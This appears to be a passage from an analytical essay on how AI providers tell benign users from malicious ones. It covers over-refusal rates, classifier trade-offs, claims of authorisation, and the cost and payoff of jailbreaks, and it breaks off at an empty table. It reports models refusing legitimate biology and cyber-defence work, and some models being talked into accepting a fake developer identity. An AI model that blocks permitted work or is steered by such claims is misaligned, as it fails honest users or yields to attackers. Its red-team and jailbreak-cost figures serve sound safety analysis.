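Current models make few mistakes when a request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests on both kinds of prompt in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs in production. With no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the model facilitated harm in 5.33% of responses to harmful prompts and refused none of the benign ones. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, harmful responses fell to 0.47% and refusals of benign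 prompts rose to 0.34%. For the older Claude Sonnet 5, the same change reduced harmful responses from 3.33% to 0.80% and raised refusals of benign prompts from 0.59% to 1.54%. The system prompt therefore moved both models along a curve like the one above.

Anthropic graded harshly, counting as failures some responses that refused to give an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. The trade-off also appeared in coding, where Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its immediate predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but refused more legitimate requests.

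Older public tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest's 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, are now so easy that they barely distinguish current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on 7,664 prompts (5,914 of them benign) from ten public collections. It counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models agreed, and logged blocks by providers' classifiers separately. Results on the classic over-refusal collections were close to saturated.

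A model can have low error rates on such tests without being able to sort users, because the harmful and harmless prompts contain different requests. In the running example, the defender and the attacker want the same list.

#### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are separate models that guard an assistant against jailbreaks. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples derived from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The first version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, that version cut the jailbreak success rate in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%.

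False positives depended heavily on the subject. In the full paper of the same name, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers did better at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the errors occurred partly because the classifiers could not reliably tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

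*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with two stages. The first is a *probe*, a test of the assistant's internal activity that takes very little compute and runs on every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute and evaluates the response together with the request. The probe can flag too much because a flag leads only to this second check. The system ran in the background, without blocking anything, on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%.

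Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past it, in about 198,000 attempts. No attack worked on all eight target questions, but one drew detailed answers to more than five. Testers had found 13 such attacks on the earlier design in 695,000 attempts. These results are more informative than tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, because the testers could adapt. However, the share of attempts that fail can differ from the share of malicious users a system stops, because someone who finds a working attack can reuse it and pass it on.

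The researchers compare the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first version. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new architecture may account for only a small part of the drop. Refusing 0.05% of all traffic can also still burden a few people heavily. If one message in 500 concerned the relevant chemistry or biology and every refusal fell on those messages, the system would refuse a quarter of them.

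#### Biology and cybersecurity in 2026

The burden was much larger when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, which let it release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that evaluators running a test of long tasks saw refusals on about 35% of the tasks.

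Blocked users still got an answer, but from a weaker model. This *fallback* works as a partial answer if the weaker model is less useful for harm. It suits a very broad classifier, because when nearly everyone is flagged, a flagged user is hardly more likely to be malicious than the average user. If a classifier flagged all 1,000 users in the running example, a partial answer would still be the best response to them.

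In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Anthropic still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to the weaker model. It also still blocks some requests that are very likely benign, which it calls a safety margin. The example's best threshold is one reason for such a margin, and adaptation is another. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If so, the retraining improved the curve and didn't just loosen the threshold, but the announcement gives no detection rate for either version.

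For cybersecurity, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers wrongly flag fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also mistake legitimate activity for misuse, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

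#### A benchmark of biological research prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. The prompts come in sets of three that share a task but differ in target: a human protein ("benign"), a protein from a dangerous pathogen ("borderline"), and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls ("dual-use"). Each model responded to every prompt five times, and a panel of three other models usually judged the responses. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

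Refusals depended on the task as well as the target. Anthropic's models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but all benign requests to make a protein more stable. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which the researchers take as a sign of a filter with a few standard responses rather than case-by-case reasoning.

Weidener and colleagues rank models by *Youden's J*, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. This measure weights both errors equally and ignores the base rate. The last column below shows the outcome in the running example if the refusal rate on benign prompts is the false-positive rate, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts is the detection rate, and everyone not refused gets a full answer.

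| Model | Benign tier refused | Dual-use tier refused | Youden's J | Net benefit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 411 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 664 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 232 |

Grok has the best J of the 19 models, but Opus 4.5 does better in the example because each miss counts as a loss of 300. If misuse did less harm, Grok would do better. Opus 4.7 is hard to defend on either measure. It refused far more benign prompts than its predecessors, which already refused every dual-use prompt, and in the example it does worse than giving every user a partial answer.

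The last column is only an illustration, because the tiers classify proteins, not users. The dual-use prompts are still framed as legitimate research, and a scientist designing a molecule that binds a toxin may well be working on an antidote. A model that refuses every such request is screening by topic and turns away some benign users.

### Judging the technical content

Linder and colleagues argue that refusals in cybersecurity should depend on the technical substance of a request, not on a guess about the user's intent. Malicious users can hide their purpose, and banning whole topics would also block defenders. In the researchers' framework, experts rate each request on five properties and ignore any stated purpose.

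| Property | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the response carry out? | Almost none to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm? | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise does the response demonstrate? | Non-expert to ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much could it improve the user's security? | Negligible to essential |
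| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often would such a request arise in honest work? | Almost never to routinely |

Requests that sound alike can differ in how much the assistant's help would contribute to an attack. Scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally. Writing a working exploit as well contributes meaningfully, and finding targets and running the exploit against them comes close to automating the whole attack.

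Contribution, risk and complexity together give an estimate of what an attacker gains from one response. Benefit and frequency give an estimate of what defenders gain across all their requests. Complexity also affects defenders' gain, because a difficult answer can help those who lack the skill to work it out themselves.

The framework leaves the decision rule to the provider. One sample policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy is too strict. It would refuse a request to review and strengthen the configuration of an organisation's domain names because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though the request contributes almost nothing to an attack. Two other policies use all five properties in a decision tree and allow the request.

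The researchers reached the five properties by trial and error. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, rated them, and looked for pairs with identical ratings that a sensible policy would treat differently. Each such pair led them to redefine or add a property, until they found no more obvious counterexamples.

In one comparison, a user asks how to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts, and another asks how to make a script run whenever someone logs into Windows. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in the same category. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common in honest work, so a policy could refuse it and still answer the Windows one.

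The evidence for the framework consists of worked examples like this one and the inconsistent responses of three leading models. Linder and colleagues did not measure how many benign or malicious users any of the policies would refuse. The ratings also depend on judgement. Experts mostly agreed about contribution but disagreed about the skill needed to extract data from one kind of Windows password database, and their estimates of frequency reflected the places where they had worked. A provider would need an automatic classifier to apply the ratings at scale, and the researchers leave building one to others.

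The five properties cover most of what the pooled rule needs, including the benefit, the harm and some idea of how many benign users ask, but not how many malicious users ask. Linder and colleagues list that number as a possible addition, and suggest that the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more than the frequency of defensive use alone. Without that number, a policy has no base rate for malicious use. A request that few legitimate users make could still come almost entirely from them, as with rare administrative tasks.

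Rating content makes a classifier harder to evade. An attacker can delete a suspicious phrase without losing anything, but one who needs a working exploit has to ask for it at some point, and leaving it out of the request produces a less dangerous answer. However, the framework treats a defender and an attacker alike whenever they ask for the same thing. It can help a provider choose a good response to each kind of request, but it sorts users only to the extent that defenders and attackers ask for different things.

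The content of a request can sometimes help separate benign users from malicious ones. Fable 5.1 looks for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often lack it. Obtaining a company's private source code is much harder than rewording a request, so this signal is hard to fake. However, it doesn't separate the two groups when the software is open source, and the rule also blocks honest researchers who have only the compiled program.

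The framework also rates each prompt alone, without the earlier conversation or the user's history. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, the company's own account of the work, calls prompt-level evaluation necessary but not sufficient, because it can miss an attack split over many requests, as GTG-1002 was. Ignoring context also discards evidence that might favour a benign user, so a penetration tester with a signed contract gets the same rating as a stranger for the same prompt. Linder and colleagues suggest that providers could set different policies for users who have verified their identity.

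## What users say about themselves

Letting users explain themselves is the obvious remedy for ratings that ignore who is asking, but the provider cannot check what they say. In the running example, a benign user could add "I maintain this program" or "I am a security researcher" to the request for a list of weaknesses, and either sentence takes seconds to type.

### Why a free claim cannot separate the types

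Suppose only benign users made the claim, and the provider gave claimants full answers and refused everyone else. A malicious user would then get nothing by staying silent and 10 by typing one sentence. This violates the incentive constraint, which requires silence to be at least as good for malicious users as making the claim. All ten malicious users would therefore make it, and 1% of claimants would again be malicious.

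The argument holds for other numbers too, because benign and malicious users both prefer a full answer to a partial one and a partial one to a refusal. If some wording gets a better response, everyone who knows about it will use it. The provider is then again giving everyone the same response, and its best option is the partial answer, which nets 246.

Economists call statements that take no effort to make and cannot be checked *cheap talk*. The founding paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), shows that cheap talk can be informative if the two sides want similar things. In a simple version, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a decision-maker has to guess it. The decision-maker wants an exact guess, the adviser wants one that is 0.1 too high, and each loses the square of the distance from the guess they want. The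 adviser cannot credibly report the number, because the decision-maker expects exaggeration. At most, the adviser can credibly convey whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the adviser wanted a guess at least 0.25 too high, nothing they said would be informative.

People who ask for health or financial advice have little reason to lie, since false details would get them worse advice. An attacker who wants a working exploit has a strong reason to lie, because the provider wants to withhold what the attacker is asking for. Even truthful details may not improve advice much. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), adding up to five facts about the user raised the safety score of advice for highly vulnerable people from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, and changed little for others.

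A statement that weakens the user's own case is easier to believe. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked five models to set up experiments on other AI systems. When the user said the experiment was not for research, Claude declined 51% of requests, up from 15–17%, and the Chinese model Kimi declined 55%, up from 13–18%. Like OpenAI's rule about stated harmful purposes, these refusals affect only users who volunteer the information, and those users can learn to leave it out.

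### Adding an unreliable lie detector

Sometimes other evidence contradicts a user's claim, as when someone who says they maintain a program asks questions that its maintainer would not need to ask. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* studies a general version of this. In its model, a sender of one of two types sends one of two messages, and a detector raises an alarm more often when the message is false. The receiver then guesses the sender's type from the message and whether the alarm was raised.

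Both types want the receiver to guess wrong, so the game has no separating equilibrium. What happens instead depends on the prior, meaning the share of each type among senders:

- If nearly all senders are of one type, the receiver ignores both the message and the alarm, and the types pool.
- If one type is common but less dominant, the types still pool, but only one of the two messages can support this.
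- In the middle range, pooling breaks down. Both types randomise between messages, and the result is partial separation.

In one of the paper's examples, the detector catches 90% of lies and raises false alarms on 30% of true messages. With the payoffs in that example, partial separation occurs when one of the types makes up between about 19% and 67% of senders. The receiver ignores everything when that share is below about 9% or above about 83%. The paper also proves that detectors tuned to catch more lies, even though they raise more false alarms, lead to more honest messages than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms.

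Refusal is different because benign users have no reason to lie. Suppose the provider refuses anyone who makes no claim and answers claimants in full unless a detector raises an alarm. The detector flags 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones. A malicious user gains nothing by staying silent but has a 10% chance of gaining 10 by lying, so everyone makes the claim. Only the detector then separates malicious users from benign ones, and the provider nets 640.5, the same as with a classifier that had the same error rates.

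The best response also depends on the share of users who are malicious. The provider should answer in full even after an alarm if that share is below about 0.012%, and refuse even without an alarm if it is above about 20%.

A provider could discourage lying by giving a partial answer to users who make no claim about themselves and nothing to anyone its detector flags as lying. Suppose the partial answer is worth 0.5 to a malicious user. If the detector catches 96% of lies, lying is worth only 0.4 on average, so malicious users stay silent and only honest users make the claim. This separates the two groups fully, but malicious users will lie again if the provider stops refusing honest users who are flagged or stops helping silent users it knows are malicious. The policy also nets less than refusing all silent users with the same detector: 940.5 − 150 = 790.5, compared with 820.5.

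### The cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when real defenders explain themselves. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from legitimate defenders, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

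The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. They refused more often when a request contained vocabulary associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and when the student claimed to be authorised, for example by mentioning the defending "blue team".

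| Feature of the request | Refusal rate with it | Refusal rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claim of authorisation, among requests with offensive vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned that attackers often pretend to have permission.

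The comparison is partly observational, because students chose what to write and may have explained themselves more often when their request sounded dangerous. The researchers therefore also rewrote refused requests to remove the claim while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claim itself matters. But models respond inconsistently, so some refused requests would probably have succeeded if resubmitted unchanged, and the researchers describe no control for this.

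The groups were also small. The published percentages imply that just over 100 requests contained a claim of authorisation and that about ten contained both a claim and offensive vocabulary, so the 50.0% refusal rate represents about five refusals. The researchers found claims by searching for keywords, and counted even ordinary phrases such as "our network". In a sample of 200 responses, their automatic detector labelled 50% as refusals, while human annotators labelled 35%.

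Claims and vocabulary also explained little of the overall pattern of refusals. A classifier using only these two features ranked a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning did so 83% of the time.

Newer tests have not repeated the competition, but some have varied how a prompt describes the user. Weidener and colleagues used a system prompt that described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. On 12 benign protein-design prompts, with five attempts at each, refusals rose from 41.7% to 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 91.7% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.7. For each model, the uncertainty ranges with and without the description overlap, so the safest reading is that the description did not help. Three models from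 other companies rarely refused with or without it.

Personal details may also make models more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents tended to refuse harmful tasks more often when they had a short biography of the user, whether or not the biography mentioned a mental health condition. A simple jailbreak prompt could weaken the effect.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 simulated attacks by four models, in which every prompt presented the work as an authorised penetration test. No model kept refusing after the controlling program restated the authorisation once. Claims of authorisation evidently do not always backfire, although the models might have complied just as readily without them.

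### Why a claim can count against the user

A provider can reasonably treat a claim of good faith as a bad sign. Suppose that 10% of benign users and 90% of malicious ones say they are authorised. Of the 1,000 users in the running example, 99 benign and 9 malicious ones make the claim, so 8.3% of claimants are malicious. Only one of the other 892 users is malicious, or 0.11%. The provider should therefore refuse the claimants and answer everyone else in full, for a net gain of 891 − 300 = 591. This is much better than 246, but 99 benign users are refused because they said they were authorised.

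The 90% is invented, and the real figure can't be estimated from the competition because it had no malicious users. The calculation shows how a model trained on past jailbreak attempts could reasonably learn to distrust such claims, but it doesn't show that this is why the three models did.

The policy also stops working when malicious users notice it. If all ten stop making the claim, the same full answers net 891 − 3,000 = −2,109. Everyone who still makes the claim is then honest, so the provider would do better to give those users full answers and everyone else partial ones. But malicious users would then have a reason to make the claim again.

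The cycle ends only when making the claim no longer changes the response. If 10% of benign users still make the claim, and between about 2% and 26% of malicious users do too, the provider does best to give partial answers both to users who make it and to those who don't. Users then gain nothing by adding or dropping the claim, and the provider nets 246 again. The claim may still be evidence of good or bad faith, but too weak to affect what the provider should do.

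Benign users also adapt. The students in the competition could have learned to leave out true statements about their role. A provider that penalises such statements therefore loses honest information and makes it harder to use explanations to improve answers.

### Questions that change the answer

A clarifying question can help if users with different purposes need different answers. "Are you authorised?" has an obvious right answer, so malicious users mainly learn what to say from being asked. This is a good reason for the rule in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec against asking about intent to decide whether to refuse. By contrast, asking which framework the program uses helps the assistant write a better fix, and an attacker who answers gets a fix too.

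Suppose such a question raises the value of a partial answer to each benign user from 0.4 to 0.7, the time spent answering it takes away 0.05, and the harm stays at 15. The provider's net benefit is then 643.5 − 150 = 493.5, about twice as much as before. This gain holds even if malicious users lie, but it requires finding something that helps defenders without helping attackers. That may be impossible when a researcher needs a working exploit.

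In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when benign users explain why they are asking after an unhelpful response. They took 398 requests that looked harmful, gave each a benign purpose and simulated conversations with 14 models. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that the question is for a marketing course. The researchers listed the information each benign purpose called for and measured how much of it the models supplied.

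| Condition | Share of the needed information supplied, across models |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 10.5–37.6% |
| Request with its purpose stated at once | 25.1–72.1% |
| Purpose explained over several turns | 37.0–75.2% |

When users justified a request, the model's responses supplied 16.4 percentage points more of the needed information than its average response. When users objected to a refusal without adding anything new, the responses supplied 7.1 points less than average. A stated purpose can change what the user needs, while a claim of authorisation only supports the original request. The marketing student, for example, needs to know how brands imitate a celebrity's tone, not how to fool the celebrity's followers. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with the competition study.

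The explanations also made some models less safe. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of conversations with at least one harmful response was 4.3 percentage points higher than the share of first responses that were harmful. For Qwen3-Next-80B, it was 55.6 points higher. Longer conversations give a model more chances to produce something harmful, so the explanations probably account for only part of the increase. The simulated users were all benign, but a malicious user could have typed the same explanations and received the same harmful responses.

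*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 115 sets of prompts to compare versions of the same task with a benign, ambiguous or malicious purpose. Models that were safe on average often gave an unsafe response to at least one version of a task. For ambiguous requests, general answers about the original topic were often unsafe even when they contained no instructions. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that in detail. A clarifying question could help an assistant choose a safer task that the user would find useful.

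In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations with AI, users and mental health professionals wanted assistants to ask for clarification before refusing. Users felt insulted or watched when an assistant misread their intentions, but they also recognised the need to guard against misuse.

Telling a model to ask questions may not make it better at recognising harmful requests, though. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. It measured how well each model's refusals distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and the running example's classifier would score about 2.9. Models scored 2.28 when told to clarify unclear intentions, slightly below the 2.46 they scored when told to answer directly.

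Changing the system prompt mainly affected how readily models refused. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritise refusal than when told to answer directly. Gupta and Tanwisuth scored a single response to each request, so the test does not show how much a model could learn from a user's reply. The three most advanced models were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

### Details and promises that are costly to fake

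A claim can distinguish benign users from malicious ones if it is harder for malicious users to make, as education does for workers in Spence's example. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, discuss signalling games in which lying reduces the sender's payoff, including a model of faked GPS signals in which some types send the same signal and others can be told apart by theirs.

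In the running example, suppose the provider gives full answers to users who supply some detail about their work and refuses everyone else. Benign users will supply the detail if the burden of doing so is less than 1, and malicious users will fake it if the burden is less than 10. The detail can therefore separate the two groups perfectly only if faking it is more than ten times as burdensome as supplying it honestly.

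Technical knowledge probably no longer meets this standard. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested five AI systems by telling them that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. It then asked each system to write a test that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. Claude declined, and ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote tests, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The researchers had prepared these answers from public information and general engineering explanations.

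This staged demonstration shows that a model can reason its way to a false conclusion, but not how often that happens. The mistake did not give the user more access. According to Qwen's and Mistral's replies, the new status unlocked nothing, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets such as passwords for other services. But a provider that used such a conclusion to decide who gets a full answer would be relying on a test that anyone with good reference material, or another AI model, could pass.

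Evidence that the assistant can observe for itself is often harder to fake. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that refused to test a Wikipedia login system for a self-described Wikipedia security engineer because it could not verify the person's job or permission. The paper proposes that agents examine the target before deciding, since its address alone may be misleading. Current agents rarely do this well. In 800 attempts on realistic government, healthcare, power and transport sites, agents recognised the kind of system and then refused only 18 times. Examining the target can show whether a site is real, but not whether its owner has agreed to the test.

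Another way to deter lying is a legal attestation, in which the user signs a statement about their purpose and risks punishment if it is false. A malicious user who gains 10 from an answer will not sign falsely if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty is more than 10. With a 2% chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed 500. An honest user gains only 1 from the answer, so even a 0.2% chance of receiving the same penalty by mistake would cancel the benefit. The threat also does little to deter an attacker who signs with a false name or lives beyond the reach of the courts, so an attestation is much more useful when the provider has checked the signer's identity.

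## When misrepresentation pays: the incentive to jailbreak

A malicious user can also use a jailbreak to pass as someone the rules would help. Unlike a one-line claim about a job, a jailbreak can take a lot of effort and may still fail, so malicious users have to decide whether to try.

### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose the provider refuses a malicious user's plain request. Let *s* be the chance that a jailbreak succeeds, *g* the value of the answer to the user and *c* the cost of an attempt. Trying pays when

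*s* × *g* > *c*.

In the running example, *g* is 10. Suppose an attempt takes effort equivalent to 2. If half of all attempts succeed, each is worth an expected 5, so all ten malicious users try. Five succeed and do 1,500 of harm. If better safeguards cut the chance of success to 10%, an attempt is worth only 1 and nobody tries. Deterrence then prevents the 300 of harm that one success among ten attempts would have done. It begins once the chance of success falls below 20%.

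The same rule applies to people who keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance *s* of working, they need 1/*s* attempts on average, so the average cost of a success is *c*/*s*. That is 4 when half of attempts work and 20 when a tenth do. In the first case, all ten malicious users eventually get the answer and do the full 3,000 of harm. Blocking half of all attempts therefore wastes persistent attackers' time but doesn't reduce the harm they do. To deter them, the provider has to raise the average cost of a success above the attacker's gain.

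Attackers differ in skill, so deterrence would be gradual in practice. Suppose the effort needed for one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across the ten malicious users, and each tries at most once. At a 50% chance of success, five try and 2.5 succeed on average. At 10%, one tries and 0.1 succeed on average, so a fivefold drop in the chance of success reduces misuse 25-fold.

But effort is a poor test of good faith. Education sorts the workers in Spence's example because it is easier for the more productive ones. Getting round a refusal may be equally hard for benign and malicious users, but benign users gain only 1 from the answer, while malicious users gain 10, so benign users give up sooner. Any obstacle that takes between 1 and 10 units of effort to overcome, measured on the same scale, keeps out benign users and lets in malicious ones. An assistant that gives way to the most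 persistent users would have the same problem.

### Other sources limit the gain

The gain in this rule is uplift, so it depends on what help the attacker can get elsewhere. Suppose someone releases a new *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and it gives attackers seven-tenths of what they wanted. The gain from a jailbreak is then only 3, and at a cost of 2 it is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 67%. The provider may see fewer attacks, but much of the misuse has moved to the open-weight model.

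If the harm the assistant adds per malicious user falls in the same proportion, from 300 to 90, refusal also prevents less harm. Full answers to everyone would then net 990 − 900 = +90, but partial answers would still net more, at 396 − 45 = +351. This assumes that benign users gain nothing from the new model. If the new model also replaced seven-tenths of the assistant's benefit to them, the ratio of harm to benefit and the cut-offs would stay the same.

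A competitor with weak safeguards limits the gain in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. If Grok or Gemini is good enough for an attacker's purpose, defeating the safeguards of Claude or GPT saves the attacker at most $300.

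Open-weight models can be even easier to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published this through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.

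The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and others can often undo the model's refusal training.

How long a provider's refusals matter therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate. It looks up when a public proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

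The lag on cyber tasks appears somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. That summer, AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. CAISI's tests, however, suggest that GLM-5.2 lags less on cyber than overall, with cyber abilities similar to those of a model about four months older and overall abilities similar to those of one about six months older.

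If these lags persist, refusing help that only the newest models can give delays some misuse by three to seven months. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and its value depends on how people use the time. If a software company repairs a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it, the delay prevents the attack for good. Where no defence is available, the delay may only postpone the harm.

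Open-weight models can also be cheap. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated cyberattack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants one of those exploits has little reason to spend more than that on a jailbreak.

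### The measured cost of defeating safeguards

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records how long AISI experts took to defeat the safeguards of two closed models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, this took 10 minutes with one model, using an already public weakness, and more than seven hours with the other, which required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. These times include failed attempts, so they correspond to *c*/*s*, the effort needed for one success.

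The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any safer in AISI's comparison, where scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work each company put into its safeguards.

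AISI also suggests that a topic is easier to defend when it has few benign uses. A provider can then refuse broadly without turning away many benign users. In the running example, the topic is harder to defend because 99% of the people requesting a list of vulnerabilities are benign.

Tests commissioned by developers can involve much more effort. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers and found one attack that worked on most of the target questions. That total isn't comparable with AISI's seven hours, because it combines the work of many people, most of whom never found such an attack.

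A jailbreak would be worth less if it produced worse answers. If answers lost 30% of their value, for instance, an attempt in the running example would need a success rate above 29%, instead of 20%, to be worthwhile. AISI found little such loss. It developed universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But AISI's experts were looking for strong attacks, and attacks that take less effort may well produce worse answers.

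### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Whether seven hours is a serious obstacle depends on what the attacker is trying to do. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate risk from such measurements. Their *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, is meant to show that an assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm through novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

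The method has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attempt would involve.
2. A *red team*, hired to attack the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same assistant without safeguards). This gives a curve for each member, relating time spent to requests fulfilled.
3. The developer combines the curves, adds time for account bans and extrapolates. The result is *E*(*r*), the extra time needed to get *r* requests answered.
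4. The developer estimates how a novice's chance of success would rise with time if the assistant had no safeguards, then delays that curve by *E*(*r*). Progress that took *t* weeks now takes *t* + *E*(*r*).

The annual risk is then

*a* × *D* × ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *P*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep working. The developer calculates this for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for one with no assistant. The difference is the uplift.

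In an invented example, novices make 100 attempts a year and spend 20 weeks on each, working 40 hours a week. Their chance of success grows in proportion to the time they spend, and after the full 20 weeks it reaches 0.4% without an assistant and 2% with an unprotected one.

| Situation | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
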